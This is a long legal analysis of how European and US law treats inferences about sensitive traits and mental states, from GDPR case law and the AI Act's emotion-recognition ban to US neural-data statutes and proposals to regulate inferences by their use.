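- In *OT* (C-184/20, 2022), Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare private interests, and a state commission published such declarations online. They could include the name of a spouse or partner. The Court held that publishing the name was processing of sensitive data, because readers could deduce the person's sexual orientation from it.
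- *Meta v. Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023) concerned data that Facebook's owner collected about people's visits to other websites, which might include dating sites or party websites. The Court held that Article 9 applies if the data allow sensitive information to be revealed. It doesn't matter whether that information is correct or whether the company was looking for it.
- In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), a German pharmacist sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon. The Court held that the customers' orders were health data, even though a customer might be buying for someone else. A certain degree of probability was enough.

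Advocate General Szpunar, the Court's adviser in *Lindenapotheke*, had recommended the opposite, because an order for a common medicine supports only hypothetical conclusions about the buyer's health. His concern is reasonable. People who liked Hello Kitty on Facebook were more likely to be Democrats, so a receipt for a Hello Kitty lunchbox is weak evidence of the buyer's political opinions. If Article 9 covered that receipt, shops would need explicit consent for almost everything they record.

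The Court hasn't said how probable an inference must be for Article 9 to apply. One workable rule would apply it only when a company draws the sensitive inference, or gives the data to someone who is likely to draw it. This rule would exclude the lunchbox, but it is hard to reconcile with *Meta*, where the Court didn't require the company to have any interest in the sensitive information.

Post's case was easier because the company recorded its inferences next to people's names. A chatbot that adjusts its answers to a user's apparent politics may never store a political label for that user. The company running it would probably still be processing sensitive data under the reasoning in *Meta*, but no European court seems to have ruled on this.

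### Emotions and intentions

Emotions and intentions are not on the Article 9 list. An inference about either gets the stricter protection only if it also reveals something that is listed:

| Inference about an employee | Covered by Article 9? |
|---|---|
| Supports the Greens | Yes, as a political opinion |
| Is probably depressed | Yes, as health data, which include mental health |
| Is angry with her manager | No |
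| Is bored in meetings | No |
| Plans to resign | No |
| Plans to join a trade union | Unclear, because the list mentions only membership |

The GDPR still applies to every row. The employer needs a legal basis, must use the data fairly and for a specified purpose, and must tell the employee about the data. But the law protects her plan to resign less strongly than her vote, even though she may care more about hiding the plan.

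The distinction also gives developers a reason to choose labels carefully. If software detects a flat voice and slow replies, its developer can call the result "low engagement" instead of "signs of depression". Under the reasoning in *Lindenapotheke*, a court could disregard the label when the data make an illness likely, but an employee who wanted to challenge it would first have to find out what the software measured.

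### What the person can do

A man who suspects that Post has recorded him as a keen supporter of a party he detests can demand a copy of his data, including the score, under Article 15. In another case against the company, *RW v. Österreichische Post* (C-154/21, 2023), the Court of Justice held that people can normally also learn exactly who received their data. Companies are supposed to tell people about data obtained from other sources without waiting to be asked. Post didn't do this properly, according to 2B Advice's *Data protection violations in direct marketing* (2025), which summarises the ruling on the fine.

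Correcting the score is harder. Under guidance that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the right to correction covers profiles and scores as well as the data behind them. The guidance gives the example of a patient placed by a computer in a group likely to develop heart disease. Even if he never falls ill, the statement that he belongs to a high-risk group can be accurate, so he can only add his own statement to the record.

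Post could not convincingly use the same defence, that its scores were correct statements about a group, once it had attached a "very high" score to a man's name and sold the result. The man also knows better than anyone which party he supports. A company could more plausibly dispute a person's account of their emotions, by claiming that its software had detected anger they wouldn't admit to.

The right to object is more useful here. A company that uses data for direct marketing, including profiling for that purpose, must stop as soon as the person objects. For most other commercial uses, it can continue if it shows compelling grounds that outweigh the person's interests.

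Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Refusing someone a loan has such an effect, though sending them a political leaflet seldom does. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), a bank refused a woman a loan after a German credit agency scored how likely she was to repay. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sold employers "likely to resign" scores.

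People can also ask how an automated decision works. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used the customer's data. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might help. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

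These two rulings fill much of the gap that *YS* left, but only for automated decisions with serious effects. They may not cover a manager who reads an "engagement score" and then makes his own decision.

### Damages for a feeling of exposure

One man sued Post for 1,000 euros after learning that it had linked him to a political party. Post hadn't passed his score to anyone, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise*. He said the score had caused him great upset, a loss of confidence and a feeling of exposure. Austrian courts awarded damages only for harm above a certain level of seriousness, so the Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR allowed this.

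In case C-300/21, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a company that breaches the GDPR doesn't automatically owe compensation (*Mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise to a right*, 2023). The person claiming compensation has to prove that the breach caused actual damage, but the damage doesn't have to be serious. National courts decide how much to award.

The ruling therefore accepts in principle that a wrong inference can harm someone even if nobody acts on it, but it doesn't explain when such harm counts as damage. EU Law Live quotes a critic who found the judgment "rather disappointing" for this reason, though its own commentator partly defends the Court. A court in Feldkirch awarded another man 800 euros over Post's scores in 2019, but an appeal court overturned the award.

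Few people will go to court over 800 euros. Awards of that size to all 2.2 million people would have cost Post about 1.8 billion euros, over a hundred times the fine. Group claims could therefore deter companies far more than individual lawsuits or the fine did, if courts accepted that each person had suffered damage.

### A right to reasonable inferences

In 2019, the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed "a right to reasonable inferences". They argued that data protection law mostly controls the data that goes into a system and does little about the quality of the inferences that come out. In their reading of *YS* and *Nowak*, the Court of Justice treats data protection law as a way to check data, not to judge whether conclusions drawn from that data are sound.

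Their right would apply to "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, or that are hard to verify and feed into important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to explain three things. For Post, these would have been:

- why it was acceptable to infer someone's politics from facts such as age, education and religion, all of which Post used
- why party scores were relevant and acceptable for choosing who received advertising
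- whether the data and method were accurate enough to say anything about an individual

People could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable. This would have given the man in Post's files a much better argument than the right to correction, because he could have objected to drawing a conclusion about him from information about a group.

One objection to a new right is that the GDPR already requires fairness, accuracy and, for risky uses, an assessment in advance. The Austrian courts stopped Post under existing law, but they did so because political opinions are on the Article 9 list. If Post had sold scores for "easily angered", no court could have relied on that list, and a general duty of fairness wouldn't have specified how accurate the scores had to be.

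Companies would also object that explaining their methods exposes trade secrets and helps people game the system. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a court or authority can examine the secret material itself, which may answer this objection. A harder problem is that "reasonable" is vague, so judges in different countries might disagree about whether a postcode is an acceptable basis for a loan decision.

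The proposal could also make accurate but intrusive inferences look legitimate. A detector that correctly identified every pregnant employee would pass any reliability test. Wachter and Mittelstadt's first two questions are meant to exclude such cases, so a law that kept only the accuracy test would fail to do much of what they intended.

The right is not in force. It would be most useful for inferences about emotions and intentions, where Article 9 doesn't help and the evidence for accuracy is weakest.

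### The AI Act's bans

The EU's AI Act bans certain systems even if the person has consented to their use. Two of these bans, in force since February 2025, concern mental states.

The first prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the bans, which courts don't have to follow, the exception is narrow and doesn't let an employer monitor general stress or look for burnout. The ban extends to job interviews, and to schools that use emotion recognition to measure pupils' attention, so it would probably cover the headbands that BrainCo tested on Chinese schoolchildren.

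The EU AI Act doesn't count fatigue and pain as emotions, so an airline may still use a detector for drowsy pilots despite the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work. The ban also doesn't cover customers, so it stops a call centre from using voice analysis to track its staff's anger but not its callers'.

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is allowed but classed as "high-risk", so developers must meet requirements on accuracy, documentation and human oversight. A lie detector for border guards, such as the one in iBorderCtrl, would also be high-risk. These requirements are not yet in force, and a separate law that the Council approved in June 2026 postpones them, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*.

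The second ban prohibits using "biometric categorisation", the sorting of people by their bodily or behavioural characteristics, to deduce their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. A company that used Kosinski's face model to label strangers as liberal or conservative would break this rule anywhere, not just at work. The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as collections of photographs, or categorising biometric data in law enforcement. The law enforcement exception is troubling because the police have more power than an advertiser to harm someone over a supposed opinion.

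Neither ban would have stopped Austrian Post, which used no biometric data. The first ban doesn't cover text for the same reason. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, and the Commission interprets the workplace ban in line with that definition. Biometric data come from measuring physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, which include the rhythm of someone's typing but not the words they type.

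So an employer can't analyse an employee's voice on a video call to see whether she resents her manager, but the ban allows the employer to have an LLM look for the same resentment in the transcript. The law treats the two differently because of the type of data used, even though words predicted how positive or negative speakers felt slightly better than their voices did. The GDPR still applies to the transcript, and software that evaluates workers' performance or behaviour counts as high-risk under the Act's employment rules.

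A practical reason for leaving text out is that an assistant must recognise anger in an email to draft a tactful reply, and lawmakers could hardly ban that in every office. They could instead have banned using such inferences to judge employees, which would still have allowed the assistant.

Fines for breaking either ban can reach 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, but authorities could not impose them until August 2025, and many countries were late in naming the authorities responsible. No such fine seems to have become public by the end of 2025. The clearest European penalty for emotion recognition came under the GDPR in 2022, when Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (roughly 700,000 euros) for using software to detect emotions in recorded customer calls.

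### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR. A leaked draft would have limited most of Article 9 to data that "directly reveal" a sensitive trait, excluding traits deduced through profiling, according to Gibson Dunn (2025). Post's party scores would then have lost their special protection. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* explains that the draft would still have protected a statement such as "I support the EPP", Europe's main centre-right party.

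The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025) gives the example of a courier company that tracks its employees' phones, notices that one employee often visits a clinic at lunchtime, and infers that he is ill. The company could keep that inference on file and use it in decisions about promotion.

The Commission removed this change before publishing the proposal. Anu Talus, who chairs the board of European data protection authorities, was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

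The published proposal would instead have narrowed the definition of personal data. According to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, information would no longer be personal data for a company that had no reasonable means of identifying the person. Post knew everyone's name, so its scores would still have counted as personal data. But suppose Post had replaced the names with code numbers and sold the scores to an advertising company that couldn't match the numbers to names. That company could have argued that the GDPR didn't apply to it, even while it used the scores to choose who saw which advertisement.

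EU governments rejected this. The position they agreed on 21 October 2026 keeps the definition as it is and adds wording on data in which names have been replaced by codes, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. An earlier draft from the governments had also dropped the Commission's changes to Article 22 on automated decisions, a move EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

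They did keep a new exception to Article 9 for AI. Training data scraped from the web inevitably contain people's illnesses and opinions, and the exception would let developers process such data under certain safeguards. The compromise text of May 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), limited the exception to sensitive data that are present incidentally and that the developer has tried to keep out. It didn't cover sensitive data that users type into a chatbot, or systems that need sensitive data for their purpose. Under that wording, a company building a system to detect political opinions couldn't have used the exception. The October position also adds safeguards to the Commission's version, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

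The privacy group noyb is more alarmed by another clause, which says companies generally have a legitimate interest in using personal data for AI. In noyb's *AI* (2026), founder Max Schrems calls this "a digital expropriation of Europeans". The May text still let a person's rights override the company's interest, so "expropriation" seems too strong for that version. Noyb replies that the safeguards in the October text merely repeat duties companies already have. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that the May text deleted three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms.

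Changes to the right of access may matter just as much for inferences, because people can't dispute a score they haven't seen. The governments want to make it easier for companies to deal with "unfounded or excessive" requests. According to netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus*, a study by the European Trade Union Institute concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights.

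None of this is law yet. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the governments' position, and the European Parliament expects to agree on its own position in February 2027, as Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Parliament and the governments will then negotiate, and the courts' broad reading of Article 9 stands until they finish.

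### Guidance on neural data

European law has no separate category for brain recordings. In 2024, the Spanish data protection authority and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published a joint paper on neurodata. According to Blasi Casagran, the paper concludes that neural data can be personal data and often belong to a special category, because they may reveal "the most intimate personal thoughts and feelings".

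The reason is sensible, but the Article 9 list doesn't include thoughts or feelings. Blasi Casagran adds that brain data often count as both health and biometric data. But biometric data fall under Article 9 only when someone uses them to uniquely identify a person, so a headset's concentration score may be only ordinary personal data, as it may be under Chile's new law.

The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, goes further in draft guidance that interprets its data protection treaty, Convention 108. The *Draft Guidelines on Data Protection in the context of neurosciences* (2025) restrict inferences about emotions, memories, intentions and preferences when the person hasn't given informed consent, when the inferences are unrelated to the original purpose, or when they could lead to manipulation or discrimination. Only medical and scientific researchers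 could use neural data to infer political beliefs or private memories. Companies couldn't do so for commercial purposes, even with the person's consent.

That last rule is stricter than the GDPR, under which explicit consent would normally be enough. It makes sense if customers can't judge what a future decoder will extract from a recording. But it also stops an adult from buying a service she understands and wants, and if the service works, she loses a real benefit.

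The draft is less clear about its scope. It defines neural data as personal data from the brain or nervous system, but a passage in square brackets suggests that data from the peripheral nerves may not be personal data at all. Data are personal if they relate to an identifiable person, whichever nerves they come from. The draft also defines "mental information" broadly enough to include behaviour and self-reports, but its ban on commercial inferences about political beliefs covers only those drawn from neural data, so it would not have stopped Austrian Post.

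The European Group on Ethics, which advises the Commission, thinks rules about individuals' data are too narrow a response. Its September 2026 statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, asks regulators to look at whole "infrastructures", meaning the devices, models, cloud services and business practices that turn brain recordings into products. The group accepts that many of the capabilities it discusses are still unevenly developed, and says regulation should be proportionate to what systems can do now and could plausibly do later.

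Post's scores show why data rights may not be enough. The people who answered its polls were anonymous, so the GDPR gave them little control over what Post learned from their answers. Post then applied the results to people who had never taken part. Those people could object to their own scores but had no say over the model that produced them. A headset company's customers would be in the same position.

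## Should the law protect brain data only, or any inference about the mind?

European law has no separate category for brain recordings, but the law firm Cooley (2026) lists four American states that have created one: Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut. Each state added brain data to an existing privacy law, so the amendments are short, and a few words in each definition determine which products the law covers.

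| State and start date | Nerves covered | Treatment of inferences | What a company must do | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, August 2024 | Central and peripheral | Separate rules cover inferences about health and some other traits | Get consent first | Attorney general and district attorneys |
| California, January 2025 | Central and peripheral | Excludes anything inferred from non-neural information | Let people limit certain uses | State privacy agency and attorney general |
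| Montana, October 2025 | Central and peripheral | Excludes physical effects of nerve activity, such as breathing rate | Get express consent first | Attorney general |
| Connecticut, July 2026 | Central only | Not mentioned in the definition, but people can ask to see inferences about them | Get consent first | Attorney general |

The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and peripheral nerves connect it to the rest of the body. Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, criticizes many state definitions for omitting the peripheral nerves. Of the four laws in the table, only Connecticut's omits them. Including these nerves covers fewer devices than it seems to, because most wearables measure the effects of nerve activity on the body rather than the activity itself. A watch detects the pulse, for example, and a headset camera detects pupil dilation, which Montana's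 law expressly excludes. Meta's wristband for controlling smart glasses is harder to classify because it picks up electrical activity in the forearm, which Meta could attribute to muscles and a regulator could attribute to nerves.

Colorado's definition has a more serious ambiguity. It places neural data within a wider category, "biological data", which covers information about the body only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, for identification. A company that sells a mood-tracking headband isn't trying to identify anyone. Magee, Ienca and Farahany (2024), in *Beyond neural data*, read the identification limit as applying only to non-neural data, so that EEG recordings are always protected. Other lawyers think the limit applies to neural data too, which would exclude data from most consumer headsets. No court seems to have settled the question.

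California's law is the weakest on consent. A company can collect brain data without asking first, though its customers have a right to limit some uses. That right doesn't apply if the company isn't using the data to infer characteristics about them. But California's law covers employees, while Colorado's and Connecticut's laws leave out people acting in their jobs. None of the four states gives individuals a general right to sue over misuse of their brain data.

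### One finding from three products

Suppose one company sells an EEG headband, a smartwatch and a chatbot. Through each product, it records the same inference about a customer, "low mood for the past two weeks", though she never said so. The headband's software infers this from her brain signals, the watch's from changes in her pulse and sleep, and the chatbot's from her messages about cancelled plans.

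| | EEG headband | Smartwatch | Chat log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Consent needed if the finding indicates a mental health condition, and perhaps for the recording too | Consent needed if the finding indicates a mental health condition | Same as the watch |
| California | Neural data, so she can limit some uses | Not neural, but may count as health information | Same as the watch |
| Montana | Express consent needed | Outside the neural law, but the state's general privacy law may cover it as health data | Same as the watch |
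| Connecticut | Consent needed | Not neural, but consent needed if it reveals a mental health condition | Same as the watch |

Legal protection for the inferences from the watch and the chat log depends on whether two weeks of low mood is a health condition. Colorado has the clearest rule. Its privacy regulations cover "sensitive data inferences", which include any inference a company uses to indicate someone's mental health, whatever data it started from. California's definition of neural data excludes information inferred from non-neural sources, which suggests that a mood inferred from an EEG recording may still count as neural data. California also protects the contents of messages, but not when the company is the intended recipient, so this protection doesn't cover the chat log.

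If the stored sentence were "bored with her job" instead, the watch and chat log would no longer count as sensitive in any of the four states, because boredom isn't an illness. The brain recording would keep its special status in Montana, Connecticut and California, and perhaps in Colorado. The customer would then have the most control over the brain recording, and much less over the messages in which she complained about her meetings, even though the recording is probably the least informative of the three. EEG emotion detectors do little better than chance on new people watching new films.

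Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers health information that a company derives from non-health data, including through machine learning, and lets individuals sue over violations. It would treat all three products alike if the finding were about her health, but it wouldn't cover a finding of boredom either.

### State bills and federal law in 2026

By Cooley's count, legislators in Alabama, California, Illinois, New York, Vermont and Virginia introduced nine more bills on neural data in the first six weeks of 2026. In March, Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* (2026) found that some of the proposals included data derived from behaviour and others excluded it. Both firms wrote early in the year, and it remains unclear which of the nine bills had become law by December.

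The differences between the bills matter even if none has passed, because states copy one another's wording. Illinois's SB 2994 uses almost the same definition as Montana's law. It would stop employers from relying on brain data in hiring, largely stop health insurers from using it in underwriting, and let people sue for $2,500 or more. Another Illinois bill, HB 5179, has a definition that covers only devices capable of "modifying the response" of the central nervous system to its environment, so a headband that only records might not qualify.

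California's AB 1883 would prohibit workplace surveillance tools that collect neural data or recognise emotions. The ban on emotion recognition reaches beyond the brain, although the bill's definition of neural data repeats the exclusion for non-neural sources. Companies and unions were still trying to influence California's rules in August, according to Johnson (2026), in *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?*

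Congress hasn't filled the gaps. Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey proposed the MIND Act in September 2025. It would mainly require the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, to study neural data and recommend rules. The study would also cover other signals that allow inferences about mental states, such as heart rate and eye movements. The bill doesn't seem to have passed either chamber, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027. It is also competing for attention with many other bills. Captain Compliance's *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026) counted 49 federal privacy bills by September.

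The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive practices involving brain data. But it must judge these case by case and can't regulate medical devices directly, as Antonopoulos points out in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*. The FTC doesn't appear to have brought a case against a neurotechnology company over brain data. Its closest precedents involve other kinds of data. In 2023, the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC accused it of sharing customers' mental health information with advertisers. In December 2024, the FTC accused the data broker Gravy Analytics of unfairly selling inferences about people's health, politics and religion that it had drawn from their phones' locations. The second case shows that an American regulator can treat the sale of an inference as the violation, even without a statute that names the data it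 came from.

State laws may become more uniform. According to The Record's *What brain privacy will look like in the age of neurotech*, Nita Farahany chairs a study committee on mental privacy for the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws that states may adopt. The committee will have to choose among the positions below.

### The case for treating brain data as special

Szoszkiewicz and Yuste, in *Mental privacy*, base the case on what neurotechnology can decode. They list implants that translate neural signals into speech, scanners that decode language and mental imagery, and consumer headsets that can infer "inner language", emotion and sexual orientation. The claims about implants and scanners have good support, at least when the person cooperates, but the claim about inner language doesn't, because researchers have struggled to tell apart five silently spoken words even with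 laboratory equipment. A legislator who reads the list quickly could easily assume that a consumer headset can do what an implant can.

A better argument is that the wearer can't check what a stored recording contains. Emotiv's Insight headset has five sensors, each taking 128 readings a second, so an hour of use produces about 2.3 million numbers. She can look through her old chats and delete the embarrassing ones, but she can't know which minute of an EEG recording might one day reveal a disease. That justifies strict limits on keeping raw recordings. The argument also applies to some other data, such as raw voice and eye-tracking recordings, but less to a list of purchases.

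The supposed inability to withhold brain signals is a weaker reason, except for people who depend on an implant.

Some supporters compare brain data to DNA. *Integrating mental privacy within data protection laws* openly favours "neuro-exceptionalism" and proposes specific rules for brain data, like those that protect genetic information, but it doesn't call for a new human right. Montana added brain data to its genetic privacy law.

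The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, the best-known American law on genetic information, is a precedent for protecting both direct measurements and inferences. It restricts how health insurers and employers use genetic information, and it covers family medical history as well as DNA tests. A woman whose father had Huntington's disease is protected even if she has never taken a DNA test. If the law covered only test results, an insurer could learn much the same thing by asking about her father. A brain law that followed this example would also cover depression inferred from a watch's data.

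A definition based on the source of the data has the advantage of being clear, because a company knows whether its product contains electrodes and a regulator can check. Jared Genser, a lawyer for the Neurorights Foundation, recommends starting with neural data and the inferences drawn from it (LaCasse, *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*). Under his approach, a mood score from a headband's neural recording would stay protected after the company deleted the recording, but the same score from a watch would still be unprotected.

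A law that covers only brain data gives companies a reason to replace EEG with cameras and pulse sensors, which may be cheaper anyway. *Neural Data and Mental Privacy* argues that neural data have unique features that create new risks, but that identifying those features is only the first step, because existing law might still be able to handle them. A legislature that has passed a brain privacy law may also feel it has dealt with the subject and fail to address the more common kinds of inference.

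### Covering every signal that reveals a mental state

Magee and colleagues want to replace "neural data" with "cognitive biometric data", which means neural data together with data from other bodily sensors that someone could process to infer a mental state. Mental states here can be cognitive, such as attention, affective, such as sadness, or conative, which means desires and intentions. A law using this definition would treat an EEG headband, a heart-rate monitor and an eye-tracker alike.

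Colorado's legislature unintentionally gave a good argument for this approach. It declared neural data "extremely sensitive" because they can reveal health, mental states and emotions. Magee and colleagues argue that the same reason applies to eye-tracking data, which the state left unprotected unless someone uses them for identification. They also reviewed the privacy policies of 17 companies that make brain-computer interfaces, fitness wearables, or virtual- and augmented-reality headsets. Every company making brain-computer interfaces or fitness wearables said it collected cognitive biometric data in at least some circumstances. Only one of the 17, Magic Leap, promised to process biometric data on the device by default and never collect it.

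The definition still leaves out the chat log, because a typed message doesn't come from a bodily sensor. Magee and colleagues consider the narrower scope an advantage because it gives companies a clearer standard than "mental data", a term that covers anything that can reveal a mental state. The standard is clearer, but it excludes one of the richest sources of information about what people think.

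A council of the World Economic Forum goes further. *Beyond neural data*, an October 2025 article by Pintarelli and Oxley that presents the council's consensus, calls for protection against harmful inferences about mental and health states "regardless of the data source". It argues that a law limited to neural data would leave loopholes and discourage innovation. Oxley runs Synchron, which makes brain implants, so he has a commercial interest in avoiding rules that apply only to products like his, but the argument about loopholes is still sound.

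Protecting every inference about the mind would be difficult because ordinary software makes such inferences constantly. A music app that plays quieter songs after a listener skips three cheerful ones is inferring something about her mood. A chatbot that responds gently to news of a death has inferred grief. If each inference required explicit consent, users would get so many requests that they would stop reading them, and the rule would not protect them.

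Magee and colleagues answer that regulators can publish guidance on doubtful kinds of data, as they already do under laws on biometric identification. I find this less reassuring than they do, because researchers can test whether a fingerprint identifies someone but still dispute whether a heartbeat reveals an emotion. A definition covering data that "could" reveal a mental state would have to include either almost every sensor or only those with good evidence behind them. The second choice would exempt the least accurate products, which are the most likely to misjudge what people feel.

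Colorado's rule is more practical. It lets a company draw a sensitive inference about anyone over 13 without consent if the purpose is obvious from the context, the company does not share the information, and it deletes the inference and the underlying data within 24 hours. This could exempt a chatbot that expresses sympathy and keeps no record, but not one that stores "recently bereaved" for advertisers. Few chatbots would currently qualify, though, because most save conversations. It would fit the technology better to let users keep their chat history but require the company to discard its conclusions about them.

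American lawmakers also face a constitutional problem. Yaeger (2026), writing about Minnesota, lists constitutional barriers among the fundamental challenges for neural privacy law. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of prescription records for marketing drugs, and treated creating and sharing information as speech. A company could argue that drawing an inference from a message it lawfully received is also speech. A ban on secretly recording someone's brain would be easier to defend, because it regulates how the company gets the information.

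Where lawmakers adopt a broad definition, Magee and colleagues propose a minimum set of protections: informed consent, limits on collection and purpose, rights to see and correct data, and security. These are familiar requirements. Of 23 jurisdictions in a survey they cite, 17 already required both notice and opt-in consent for sensitive data, and all 23 had security rules. The more useful proposal is for devices to process raw recordings locally or encrypt them so the company can't read them. Apple's Vision Pro headset, for example, passes on what a user selects but not everything she looks at.

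Processing data on the device doesn't help if the device then sends the company the conclusion. Magee and colleagues suggest that collecting only inferences can reduce the amount of data collected. That works for a driver's fatigue score, but an inference such as "probably depressed" can harm a job applicant more than the hour of EEG data it came from.

### Regulating what people do with an inference

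Daniel Solove, an American privacy scholar, argues in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (2026) that the attempt to list sensitive data has failed. Software can readily derive sensitive information from ordinary data, so deciding which data are sensitive becomes "nearly impossible". If the law ignores inferences, a company can easily evade it by buying shopping records and deducing an illness from them. Counting inferences, however, may turn the shopping records into sensitive data too. Solove also notes that privacy notices describe the data people hand over, and inferences go beyond what those notices disclose.

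His essay on privacy of the mind applies this to the brain. He regards protection for neural data as necessary but far from sufficient, because bodily and behavioural data also reveal mental activity. He wants states to rethink how they regulate personal data in general, not to repeal their brain data laws, and he has argued elsewhere that the law should concentrate on uses, harms and risks.

Suppose a state barred life insurers from setting premiums using any estimate of depression other than a diagnosis in the medical record. The ban would apply whether the estimate came from a headband, a watch or a chat, and whether or not it was correct. A music app could still use such an estimate to choose quiet songs. Lawmakers would not have to decide whether muscle signals count as neural data, which has no bearing on whether the premium is fair.

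José Muñoz, who contributed to a brief supporting Guido Girardi in the Emotiv case, makes a similar argument for neuroscience in The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026). Legal definitions of brain data differ between states, which complicates how laboratories collect and share recordings. He argues that use-based rules would protect basic research and the people whose data researchers use.

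Rules on use are hard to enforce because uses are easy to hide. A rejected job applicant can't tell whether the employer consulted an estimate of her mood. Enforcing a ban on using such estimates would require employers to keep records of the ones they use and show them to applicants or inspectors, but employers who ignored the ban might ignore that requirement too. A limit on collection is simpler to check, and companies that comply with it have no recordings to misuse.

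A list of forbidden uses would also miss some harms, such as self-censorship by workers who know that a headband is recording them. Hackers won't respect limits on use, and a future government might change them. Use-based rules should therefore supplement restrictions on raw brain recordings, not replace them. For decisions about jobs, insurance and credit, where the harm comes from the conclusion drawn about the person, use-based rules seem clearly better than source-based ones.

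### Research and disabled users

The burden on research depends heavily on exemptions. Colorado's and Connecticut's laws largely exempt studies conducted under the federal rules for human subjects, so a university laboratory with ethics approval is less affected. Researchers face more difficulty when they want to obtain recordings from a consumer company or reuse old data for a new purpose. A strict rule could require the company to contact thousands of former customers, many of whom would never reply.

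Such rules can also affect people who rely on brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), because decoders improve when developers pool recordings. Meta's typing decoder made far fewer errors when trained on nine people than on one, and a similar gain for implants could spare a paralysed patient hours of calibration. If every reuse needs fresh consent from every earlier patient, some of whom have died, developers will have less data to train on. Restricting harmful uses instead would allow more pooling.

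Consent can be awkward when a patient communicates only through an implant, because he may have to use the implant to agree to its terms. Vermont's H814 would require specific written consent before anyone used a BCI to bypass conscious decision-making. This is a sensible protection, but the law should make clear that a patient can "write" with the device or have a trusted person assist. Illinois's HB 5179 exempts licensed clinicians and healthcare facilities, though the exemption might not cover a manufacturer that supports a patient's implant at home.

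Implant users still need at least as much protection as other people. They have the most to lose, because a speech implant may record words they chose not to say. Mass General Brigham also warns that neural data are often harder to anonymise than other health information. The law could allow neural data to be pooled under independent oversight to improve decoders, while prohibiting the manufacturer from analysing a patient's inner speech for any other reason. Someone who can't take the device off would gain more from that prohibition than from another consent form.

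### International texts and what binds governments

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, adopted in November 2025, is closest to the inference-based position. Farahany and Ienca helped write the first draft, which used their term "cognitive biometric data". The adopted text also appears to cover non-neural data that allow inferences about mental states, though drafts and final versions differ. Stanford Law School points out that it contains no enforceable prohibitions. UNESCO's members must put its recommendations before their national authorities but don't have to pass them into law. The United States is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.

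The UN Secretary-General's report on neurotechnology in justice systems recommends rules based on both how the technology is used and where the data comes from. The report is dated 27 August, reached the General Assembly in October and makes ten recommendations to governments, according to Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026). António Guterres wants states to prohibit compulsory or coercive uses, such as brain-based lie detection and decoders that claim to read thoughts. He also wants them to give neural data the highest level of legal protection. The report's definition of neural data, as given by Global Issues, covers the structure, activity and function of the nervous system.

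The report is strongest on consent. It recommends that courts apply the highest standards of evidence to any claim that a suspect agreed to a test, because people in custody can't refuse as freely as others can. It also asks that a method be independently validated in the population it will be used on, and no test of lying or hidden knowledge seems to have met that standard for general police use. But because the report focuses on neurotechnology, its recommendations might not cover a border agency that judged honesty from a webcam, although the traveller would face the same accusation. India's Supreme Court did better in *Selvi* by treating polygraphs and brain tests alike.

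The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, leans towards regulating uses. Its October 2026 paper on neurodata governance draws on interviews and other contact with 16 companies in six countries. LaCasse reports that these companies already distinguish "inferred data", such as an AI model's conclusion about someone's emotions, from bodily measurements. One of the paper's analysts, Christina Michelakaki, said that a "one-size-fits-all approach" was unlikely to work and that rules should depend on context, purpose and risk. Her advice is sensible for a sector that includes both epilepsy implants and gaming headsets, but it gives legislators little help in deciding which uses to ban. Almost none of the companies reported dealing with data protection authorities, so even a good privacy law may need regulators who actively seek out companies.

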